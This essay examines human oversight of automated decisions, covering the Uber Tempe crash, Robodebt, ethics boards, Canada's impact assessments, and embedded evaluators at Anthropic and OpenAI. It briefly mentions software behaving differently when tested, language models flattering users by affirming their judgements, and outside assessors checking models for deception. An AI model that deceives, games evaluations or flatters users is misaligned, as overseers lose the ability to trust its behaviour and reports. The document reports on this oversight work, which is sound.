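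Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more exposed to blame in the days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has worked out what the machine did.

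### The Uber crash and the safety driver's conviction

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, followed this pattern at first. Within days, the public had seen footage of the safety driver glancing down before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, and the local police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, later published a full account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

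- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, so she was roughly 110 metres away. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, its braking system could no longer prevent one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, and relied on the driver to intervene.
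- About one second before the impact, the driver looked up.
- 0.02 seconds before the impact, the driver began to steer.

Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. After the crash, Uber made both available while its own software was driving.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by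 Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Only the driver faced criminal consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

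Elish's concept fits this case only partly. The driver had a brake, a steering wheel and enough time to use them, which is far more control than the Therac-25 technicians had. The crash came 19 minutes into the trip, and research cited by Bainbridge found that motivated people can keep watching an uneventful display for half an hour. Marc Green counters in *Death By Uber 4* that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs of the same route, and that the phrase "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault in the driver's mind. His argument explains why the driver's attention might drift better than it explains why the driver was playing a television show on a phone.

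The concept fits the consequences better. Uber had disabled two safety systems and relied instead on the attention of a driver it did not properly supervise. MIT Technology Review, writing about Elish's work, distinguishes who deserves the blame from who gets it. In Tempe, the driver deserved some of the blame and received the only conviction.

### Who could have prevented the error?

One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have taken a precaution that was worth its cost. Htin uses a formula from American negligence law, under which someone is negligent if they omit a precaution and

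B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

In the earlier staffing example, a six-minute review cost the benefits agency 13 euros more than a two-minute one and cut caseworkers' errors from 15% of cases to 5%. If an error costs 1,000 euros, the longer review prevents an expected loss of 100 euros, so by this formula the agency is negligent if it insists on two minutes. The caseworker can't take the precaution because the agency controls the workload.

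Htin also describes a double bind for social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing the score if they follow it and it turns out to be discriminatory. Htin would therefore hold deployers negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do. Developers would have to show that they had followed recognised safety standards, and both developers and deployers would have to monitor the system and report failures.

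### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that legal requirements for human oversight can themselves do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines, and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can perform the required oversight, but most research at the time contradicted this. They also make poor software look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision.

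The clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. The court let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, so long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Ben Green finds this contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at it if it may not change any. In Green's view, a court that doubted the software's accuracy should have examined it instead of relying on judges to compensate.

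Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief did the same, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Ben Green accepts that the investigation was careless, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system in a city with a large Black population even though it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

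The evidence on human reviewers has become more mixed since 2021. The clinicians who read knee scans in Beijing corrected most of the AI's errors, as did the people who checked an AI assistant's advice on default judgments. People can therefore review AI well, at least under favourable conditions. This weakens Green's first criticism but not the second, because a law that permits any software with a human reviewer will also permit software whose reviewers work under poor conditions. Green adds that even a perfect reviewer would not justify using software that violates people's rights, and might make such software harder to oppose.

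### Justify, test, then ask the public

Ben Green proposes a two-stage alternative, "institutional oversight", which moves the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt the software.

First, the agency must justify the software in writing. Green's scheme would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Checking whether two income figures match needs little discretion, so if the software does it reliably, the agency can automate most of the work. Deciding whether a family's hardship is exceptional needs a lot of discretion, so a caseworker should decide, and should use the software only if research shows that it improves the decision. If the software is also untrustworthy, the caseworker should decide alone.

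If the agency plans to combine the software with a reviewer, it must show that the combination works. It could start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then repeat the most promising ones with caseworkers. After launch, it would keep tracking overrides, for example to see whether they differ by race.

In the second stage, the agency publishes this evidence and may not use the software until the public or an elected body has approved its use. Green's model for local governments is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss the report at an open meeting and obtain the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments and justifies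 the final version in light of them.

An agency that had to publish its test results would find it hard to hide that a review took only ten seconds. The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment is only a partial safeguard, because public bodies do not have to win public approval for the system.

The scheme has its own weaknesses. It requires caseworkers to decide alone until somebody proves that software helps them, but it doesn't require proof that unaided caseworkers decide well. Companies also update software often, and a test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. A council can also approve a bad system, and an agency could then defend it by citing a democratic vote, which is more persuasive than citing a caseworker's signature.

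### Nine jobs for one person

Ben Green's test requires an agency to show that its reviewer is effective, but legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers rarely specify what the reviewer should be effective at. Lawmakers often fall into what the article calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that software is poor at judging context, adds a person who is good at it, and expects to get the strengths of both.

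Michigan's unemployment agency shows both the appeal of human review and its limits. Its software accused people of fraud and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. An audit found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure the effect of review, but review was clearly not enough to make the system acceptable.

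Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a human in the loop might do. At the benefits agency, they would look like this:

| Job | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes wrong scores, allows for unusual circumstances and counters bias |
| Resilience | Takes over, or stops the system, when the software fails |
| Justification | Gives the applicant reasons for the decision |
| Dignity | Treats the applicant as a person and not just a data record |
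| Accountability | Answers for the decision |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slows the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might have replaced |
| Interface | Helps the applicant deal with the system |

One person can do several of these jobs, but doing one well may make another harder. A caseworker who spends half an hour explaining a refusal has less time to look for errors. Some of the jobs have nothing to do with accuracy, so an agency could not evaluate them by counting correct decisions. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, whatever the law intended.

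Accountability requires the most from the agency. Crootof and colleagues accept that it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The caseworker with ten seconds per file does not have enough time, at least. Someone in that position is a "liability sponge", a term from earlier work by Elish and Tim Hwang. Holding them responsible does little to improve the next decision.

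### Dignity, explanation and appeal

Defenders of human review can accept these criticisms and still want a named person to make the decision, because they believe an applicant who loses their income is entitled to more than an accurate answer.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a decision by software alone reduces a person to their data, and involving a human shows respect in itself. In the weak version, the human matters because of what they do for the applicant, such as listening to an explanation or reconsidering the case. The strong version implies that a caseworker who spends ten seconds on a case shows the applicant respect just by being involved, but it's hard to see how if the caseworker hasn't read the file.

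The weak version is more convincing, and does not require the caseworker to be more accurate than the software. Suppose an applicant's income doubled for one month because an employer paid overdue wages. A caseworker who hears this can explain which rule applies, and the applicant can then accept the decision or appeal. Software might also give a reason, but applicants may not consider it sufficient. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. In the same study, however, it mattered far more whether the organisation had collected the data for that decision or obtained it from a third party.

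A human explanation can also mislead. If the caseworker doesn't know why the software gave a high score, the reasons in the letter may have been made up afterwards. So the reply justifies keeping a person whom applicants can reach and who can change the outcome, but not one who only signs off on the decision. It is also compatible with Ben Green's proposal, since an agency that offers every applicant a hearing can still be required to justify the software in public.

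### A disagreement no file can settle

Even an excellent caseworker faces a different kind of problem when people disagree about what the software should achieve. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications with national-language payslips and 1,000 with foreign-language payslips. Errors appear in 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, perhaps because the form confuses newcomers. The developers offer the agency two settings.

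| | National-language payslips | Foreign-language payslips |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 100 | 300 |
| Correct applications | 900 | 700 |
| Setting 1: errors flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Setting 1: correct applications flagged | 90 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Setting 1: share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 23% |
| Setting 2: errors flagged | 60 | 240 |
| Setting 2: correct applications flagged | 18 (2%) | 70 (10%) |
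| Setting 2: share of flags that are wrong | 23% | 23% |

Under setting 1, people who filled in the form correctly are equally likely to be investigated in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable for applicants with national-language payslips. Setting 2 makes flags equally reliable for both groups and spares 72 people a needless investigation, but it misses 20 more errors. Among people who filled in the form correctly, it also makes those with foreign-language payslips five times as likely to be investigated as those with national-language ones.

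The conflict is mathematical. If a share p of a group's applications contain errors, and the software flags a share t of those and a share f of the correct ones, then

share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the result differs too, unless the software never flags a correct application. Better software reduces the conflict, but caseworkers cannot learn which setting is fairer by reading the files more carefully. If each caseworker privately cleared more people in whichever group they thought deserved it, an applicant's treatment would depend on who opened the file.

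### Rahwan's formula

Rahwan proposed society-in-the-loop for disagreements of this kind, and summed it up in a formula:

society-in-the-loop = human-in-the-loop + social contract

In political philosophy, a social contract is the agreement, often only implied, that makes a government's power legitimate. People accept common rules and their enforcement because they benefit from living under them. Rahwan argues that software with broad effects on society has similar power, whether or not a government runs it.

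The first half of the formula covers goals that nobody disputes. Everyone on a plane wants to land safely, so a pilot supervising the autopilot doesn't need to consult the passengers about that goal. The second half covers two matters on which society has to agree: how to trade off conflicting values, such as security and privacy or two ideas of fairness, and who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Safer self-driving cars, for example, could protect their passengers while putting pedestrians at greater risk.

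Putting the formula into practice involves three tasks.

The first is to state the values. Designers can consult the people affected, and researchers can survey the public, as Rahwan and colleagues did with the Moral Machine, an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars. At the benefits agency, somebody would have to state whether people with correct applications should face the same risk of being flagged in every group, or whether flags should be equally reliable for every group.

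The second is to negotiate the trade-offs, which requires measuring how the decision harms people who had no part in it. The agency would count needless investigations as well as the money it recovers. It could then combine people's preferences by a voting rule, or reason from principles. Rahwan describes a proposal by Leben to program cars as people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben expects they would make the worst possible outcome as mild as they could. Applied to the risk of a needless investigation, this rule gives no reason to prefer either of the agency's two settings, because the worst-placed group faces a 10% risk under both. The agency would need some other consideration to decide between them.

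The third task is to verify that the system complies. Rahwan thinks reading the source code helps little, since discrimination often arises from how software interacts with data. Auditors should observe what the system does, for example by submitting invented applications that differ only in the language of the payslips. But software may behave differently during a test. The software in some cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Rahwan therefore wants monitoring, partly by other software, to continue once the system is in use.

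### The limits Rahwan acknowledges

Ethicists and lawyers are good at spotting moral problems, but can't always express what they want in terms that an engineer can build. A developer asked to "treat both groups fairly" still doesn't know which of the two settings to choose. Engineers, in turn, can't always describe a system's behaviour in a way that ethicists can assess. An expert board may help to translate between them, but somebody still has to choose the setting.

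Rahwan also addresses an objection from Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who wrote in the 1920s that "public opinion is not a rational force". Nobody can be well informed about every policy, and even an expert in medicine may know little about monetary policy. Lippmann wanted the public only to check the use of power, relying on experts who argue in front of it. Rahwan accepts much of this, but replies that experts cannot decide by themselves what a society should value. An economist can estimate how many errors setting 2 would miss, but has no special authority to say whether sparing 72 people justifies missing them.

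The third limit is speed. Society-in-the-loop works more like public feedback on legislation than like the review of individual cases. If the benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a day, 250 days a year, and revises its rules annually, it makes 2.5 million decisions between revisions. Public deliberation therefore cannot replace the caseworker who notices a misplaced wage the same day. Values also change as people get used to technology, as Rahwan notes of smartphones and privacy, so an agreement can go out of date.

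Rahwan concedes that democracies are, in theory, already societies in the loop, but his formula is still useful, mainly for identifying choices that existing institutions miss. A parliament that passes a benefits law decides who qualifies, but it seldom decides how many people with correct applications the agency may investigate. If nobody else chooses that number, the developers do when they set the threshold for investigation.

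### Who counts as society?

A more serious objection is that the word "society" suggests a single body that can agree, when the parties have very unequal power. The agency owns the data and chooses which settings to offer. The software company knows what other settings would be possible. The applicants need the money and usually cannot take their claim elsewhere. An agreement among these parties may reflect little more than who was in the stronger position.

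Giving everyone an equal vote would not remove the problem, because people who will never apply for a benefit would heavily outnumber those with foreign-language payslips. The majority might prefer whichever setting recovers the most money, because the mistakes would harm other people. A public consultation can also leave the decision unchanged. Ben Green notes that Detroit's police adopted facial recognition despite considerable opposition.

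Rahwan's proposal can partly meet this objection. It starts from stakeholders' competing interests, including those of the people who govern through algorithms, and requires the system to respect fundamental rights. Such rights could protect a small group from an unfavourable vote, much as Green's outright bans would. Leben's method also makes people consider positions other than their own. But the formula does not specify who takes part, who writes the options or who can refuse. An agency could therefore run a survey, ignore the benefit recipients who would have to live with the result, and claim that society had approved its software.

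### People around the loop

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) draws on sociology and studies of organisations to argue that professionals develop and maintain expertise in the workplace through their dealings with other people. Good oversight therefore depends on relationships among professionals, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people they make decisions about. Most policies instead treat oversight as a relationship between a reviewer and a machine, and expertise as something the reviewer holds individually.

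AI can weaken the first of these. A caseworker who is unsure about an odd payslip might once have asked a colleague, but a precise-looking score can make asking seem unnecessary, and a chatbot may just agree with what the caseworker thinks. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. If caseworkers get used to agreement, they may also become less willing to hear criticism from each other.

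Relationships with developers matter because caseworkers see recurring faults that only developers can repair, such as the document reader's trouble with foreign payslips. Banks recommends that developers interview a few experts and also study how professionals work. Kropp and Renner take a similar approach to automated healthcare, but include the machines in the network. In their account, a robot's capacity to act depends on the people who deploy and maintain it, which makes it harder to hold any one person responsible.

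Banks's account helps explain failures that a study of the reviewer alone would miss. A better screen, for example, would not have helped the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers stopped them from changing the software's categories. But the account is a theory, and Banks does not test whether closer relationships reduce harm. Such relationships also don't give anyone authority. A caseworker on good terms with the developers may get the document reader repaired sooner, but cannot take the software out of use if the agency's director decides the repair is too expensive. Under Ben Green's proposal, a city council could have refused to approve the software before it was used.

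## Review by ethicists, lawyers and outside assessors

A caseworker can reject a score but has no say in whether the agency should use the software. Organisations often take that question to lawyers, an ethics committee or outside technical assessors, usually before launch. These experts examine the whole system, so they can find faults that no single case would show. Most can only advise, and the organisation may be free to ignore them.

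### What each profession can find

Suppose the benefits agency wants software that checks applicants' declared income against tax records.

A lawyer would ask whether benefits law lets the agency calculate income this way, whether the agency may use tax data to do so, and whether the refusal letter tells people how to appeal. If the law does not allow the calculation, the software's accuracy does not matter.

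An ethicist looks for value choices that seem technical. For example, the agency's choice between a setting with equal rates of needless investigation and one with equally reliable flags might appear as a number in a spreadsheet. The ethicist can explain who would gain and lose under each setting, and can point out people the developers forgot, such as the children of applicants whose payments stop.

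A technical assessor tests the supplier's claims. If the supplier advertises 90% accuracy, the assessor runs the software on files that were not used to develop it, compares the results for national-language and foreign-language payslips, and checks how the software handles unreadable ones.

Approval from one profession is weak evidence that a system meets the concerns of the others. For example, software that applied an unlawful rule perfectly would pass the technical assessor's tests, and a lawful system might still misread foreign payslips.

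### From submission to follow-up

A thorough review has five steps:

1. The project team submits documents that cover the software's purpose, legal basis, data, test results and error rates for different groups, and what staff will do with its output.
2. The reviewers send questions, and the team replies in writing.
3. The reviewers meet the team and give their advice. They may support the project, attach conditions, ask the team to come back with more evidence, or oppose it.
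4. The organisation answers each point, explaining what it will change and why it rejects the rest.
5. Some months after launch, the team reports how the software has performed in real use.

An organisation under pressure to launch can easily skip the written answer and the later report.

Four powers determine how much reviewers can achieve. Reviewers with access can see the test results themselves and not just a summary. If they can publish their advice, outsiders can compare it with what the organisation did. A power to delay lets them hold up a launch until the organisation has answered, and a veto lets them stop it. Reviewers with none of these powers depend on the organisation's goodwill.

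### Knife-crime predictions in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police, one of the largest forces in England, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The committee advises the force and the elected Police and Crime Commissioner who oversees it. Its members come from universities, industry, policing, and the public and voluntary sectors. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The emergence of predictive policing*, the arrangement requires all project proposals, minutes and advice to be published, so outsiders can follow a tool for years.

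In March 2020, data analysts at West Midlands Police proposed a statistical model to predict levels of knife crime across the region (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee Briefing Note*, 2020). They presented an interim report in July. Minutes from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) record a plan to predict the number of knife crimes in each four-week period and their approximate locations. The hotspots were essentially city centres, so it is unclear how much the model would add to what officers already knew.

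In December, the officer in charge of Project Guardian, the force's work on youth violence and knife crime, briefed the committee on the project and on how the force assigned its violence work (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2021). The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner lists an evaluation of the four-week predictive tools among the committee's papers for February 2023. In December 2025, West Midlands Police was using what appears to be the same knife-crime model, which it described as rating the relative likelihood of knife crime that injures young people in each square kilometre over the next four weeks. The Guardian team uses the ratings to decide where to patrol.

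This record shows repeated scrutiny of one tool, which is more than most organisations offer, but it does not establish whether the committee's advice improved the predictions or whether the patrols prevented any injuries.

West Midlands Police changed an AI chatbot for its non-emergency phone line after members of its ethics panel raised concerns, according to the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. The force began telling callers that they were not talking to a person, and redesigned the system so that callers could bypass the chatbot and reach a person. The panel also reviewed an algorithm for estimating who might commit or suffer serious harm after a stalking case. It was worried about false alarms and missed cases, and asked the team to return after further development.

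The force can also refuse requests from committee members. In 2020, a member wanted outside legal advice on a project about modern slavery. The project team replied that the police's own joint legal service had already advised, that it knew of no precedent for going elsewhere, and that the benefit of a second opinion was unclear (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). The committee later supported putting the modern slavery tool into use, while the same programme paused its work on predicting serious violence (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2022).

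The main evaluation of the committee, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), drew on 26 interviews and is favourable but not fully independent. Marion Oswald, who led the project, also chaired the committee, although other researchers did the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*. The evaluation found that members needed enough meeting time to understand the technical details and how officers would use the results.

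### Company advisers at Google and Axon

The West Midlands committee answers to an elected official, while a company's advisers usually answer to the company that appointed them. Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and closed it nine days later. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council could not function as Google had wanted "in the current environment".

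Almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry signed a letter opposing the membership of Google's AI ethics council, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Google staff objected to including the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019), another member had already resigned, and the presence of a drone company executive had revived concerns about military uses of AI. Google had chosen the members itself, so people who disagreed with its choices could do little except campaign publicly.

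Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with influencing several of the company's decisions, including keeping facial recognition out of its products and withdrawing a tool for collecting data from social media.

In the spring of 2022, the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for use only where they might spare an officer from firing a gun. It voted 8 to 4 against the trial but set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead. On 2 June, shortly after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. The company had committed to consulting the board but bypassed it. Nine members resigned four days after the announcement.

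Axon then halted its plan for a Taser drone. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regretted that members of the ethics board had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of those who resigned, replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product, so it had no reason to rush past the board.

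The public resignations seem to have halted the project when the vote could not, but the members who left could not use that pressure again and gave up their view of Axon's future products. Axon remained interested in drones after the halt and later bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

### Canada's impact assessment

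An impact assessment is a written examination of a system's likely effects on people, normally made before the system is used. In Canada, staff at federal departments answer weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and effects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage, which places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The level determines which safeguards the department must provide.

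| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | Not required | The system |
| 2 | 26–50% | Required | The system |
| 3 | 51–75% | Required | A person |
| 4 | 76–100% | Required, with more reviewers | A person |

Peer review under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* means that qualified experts examine the system. The department must publish their full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore cannot avoid the rules by adding a caseworker who approves every score in ten seconds, as an agency might try to do under the EU's rules on solely automated decisions.

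The level is reliable only if staff answer the questions accurately. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told staff to choose the lowest-scoring option if they did not know the answer. Suppose a benefits system would score 52% with complete information, but staff do not know how refusals affect applicants with disabilities. Choosing the lowest-scoring option brings the score down to 49%, which moves the system from level 3 to level 2, and the department could then let it refuse claims without human involvement. Choosing the highest-scoring option would be safer, because it would give the department a reason to find the missing information.

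Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department also chooses its own reviewers, so it can avoid experts who are likely to object. Publishing the full review makes this easier to notice than publishing a summary.

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among those that have completed assessments. But a list of completed assessments does not show how many other systems should have been assessed. During a review of the rules, outside groups asked for a public register of automated systems, better assessments and stronger oversight, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*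 listed peer review and the timing of publication among the problems. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) includes wording from November 2024 that adds a requirement for departments to approve assessments as well as complete and publish them. Approval gives a named official some responsibility for the answers, but does not identify systems that were never assessed.

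### Article 27 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require a different kind of assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, and to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe:

- how they will use it, for how long and how often;
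- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The benefits agency would have to consider, for example, what happens to a family whose payments stop because the software misread a foreign payslip. It would then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. The agency can build on any data protection impact assessment it has already done.

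Article 27 has no scoring system, and a finding of serious risk does not automatically trigger an outside review or a human decision. The Act's preamble suggests involving independent experts and representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it. The agency could therefore write the whole assessment itself, report a serious risk and launch the software, provided it met its other legal duties.

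Article 27, like the Act's other rules for these systems, does not apply until December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. Canada's experience suggests that the authorities will need a list of the systems in use to find missing assessments.

### Robodebt and the advice that nobody had to follow

Besides its weak staff checks, Australia's Robodebt scheme had a legal flaw that government lawyers identified before it began. Unemployment payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were annual. Robodebt divided the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and treated the average as evidence of what the person had earned while receiving benefits.

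Suppose someone had no work for 13 fortnights and correctly declared no income, then found a job and earned 2,000 dollars in each of the year's other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 per fortnight. The calculation makes it look as if they hid 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits, and produces a debt they do not owe.

Before Robodebt, staff who found an income mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the scheme used their average income to calculate the debt. Checking the arithmetic more carefully would not have helped, because the error was in the averaging rule.

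In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 nevertheless indicated that the scheme needed no new legislation. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears benefits appeals overturned individual debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, and the decisions were unpublished, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised.

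The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a court case. A Federal Court judge later put the unlawful debts at more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled others about the scheme's legal basis and had failed to act on warnings. Its recommendations included opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and creating a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

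The lawyers in 2014 had enough expertise and access to see the problem, but they could not publish their advice or delay the scheme. If the rules had required officials to attach the advice to the proposal, ministers would at least have had to reject the advice knowingly. That requirement would have been much more useful than a third legal opinion.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently given outside assessors much more access than an ethics committee normally gets. Assessors used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's monitoring.

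In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions.

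METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Readers cannot fully check the wider conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have read it differently.

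OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for access, disputes and publication, and the assessors have described their own terms.

Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cautions that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. A committee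 of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

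OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Altman's promise has not been met.

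### Capture, delay and narrow membership

The reviewers in these cases had very different access, but none of them had a veto.

| Reviewers | Access | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands committee | Papers and presentations from the force | Proposals, minutes and advice | Can ask a team to return, but the force decides |
| Axon's board | Plans the company chose to share | Could report publicly | None in practice |
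| Canadian peer reviewers | Information about the system from the department | Full review or summary | System must wait for publication |
| Robodebt's lawyers | The proposal itself | None | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Own conclusions, with redactions | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | Released models only, with redactions | None announced |

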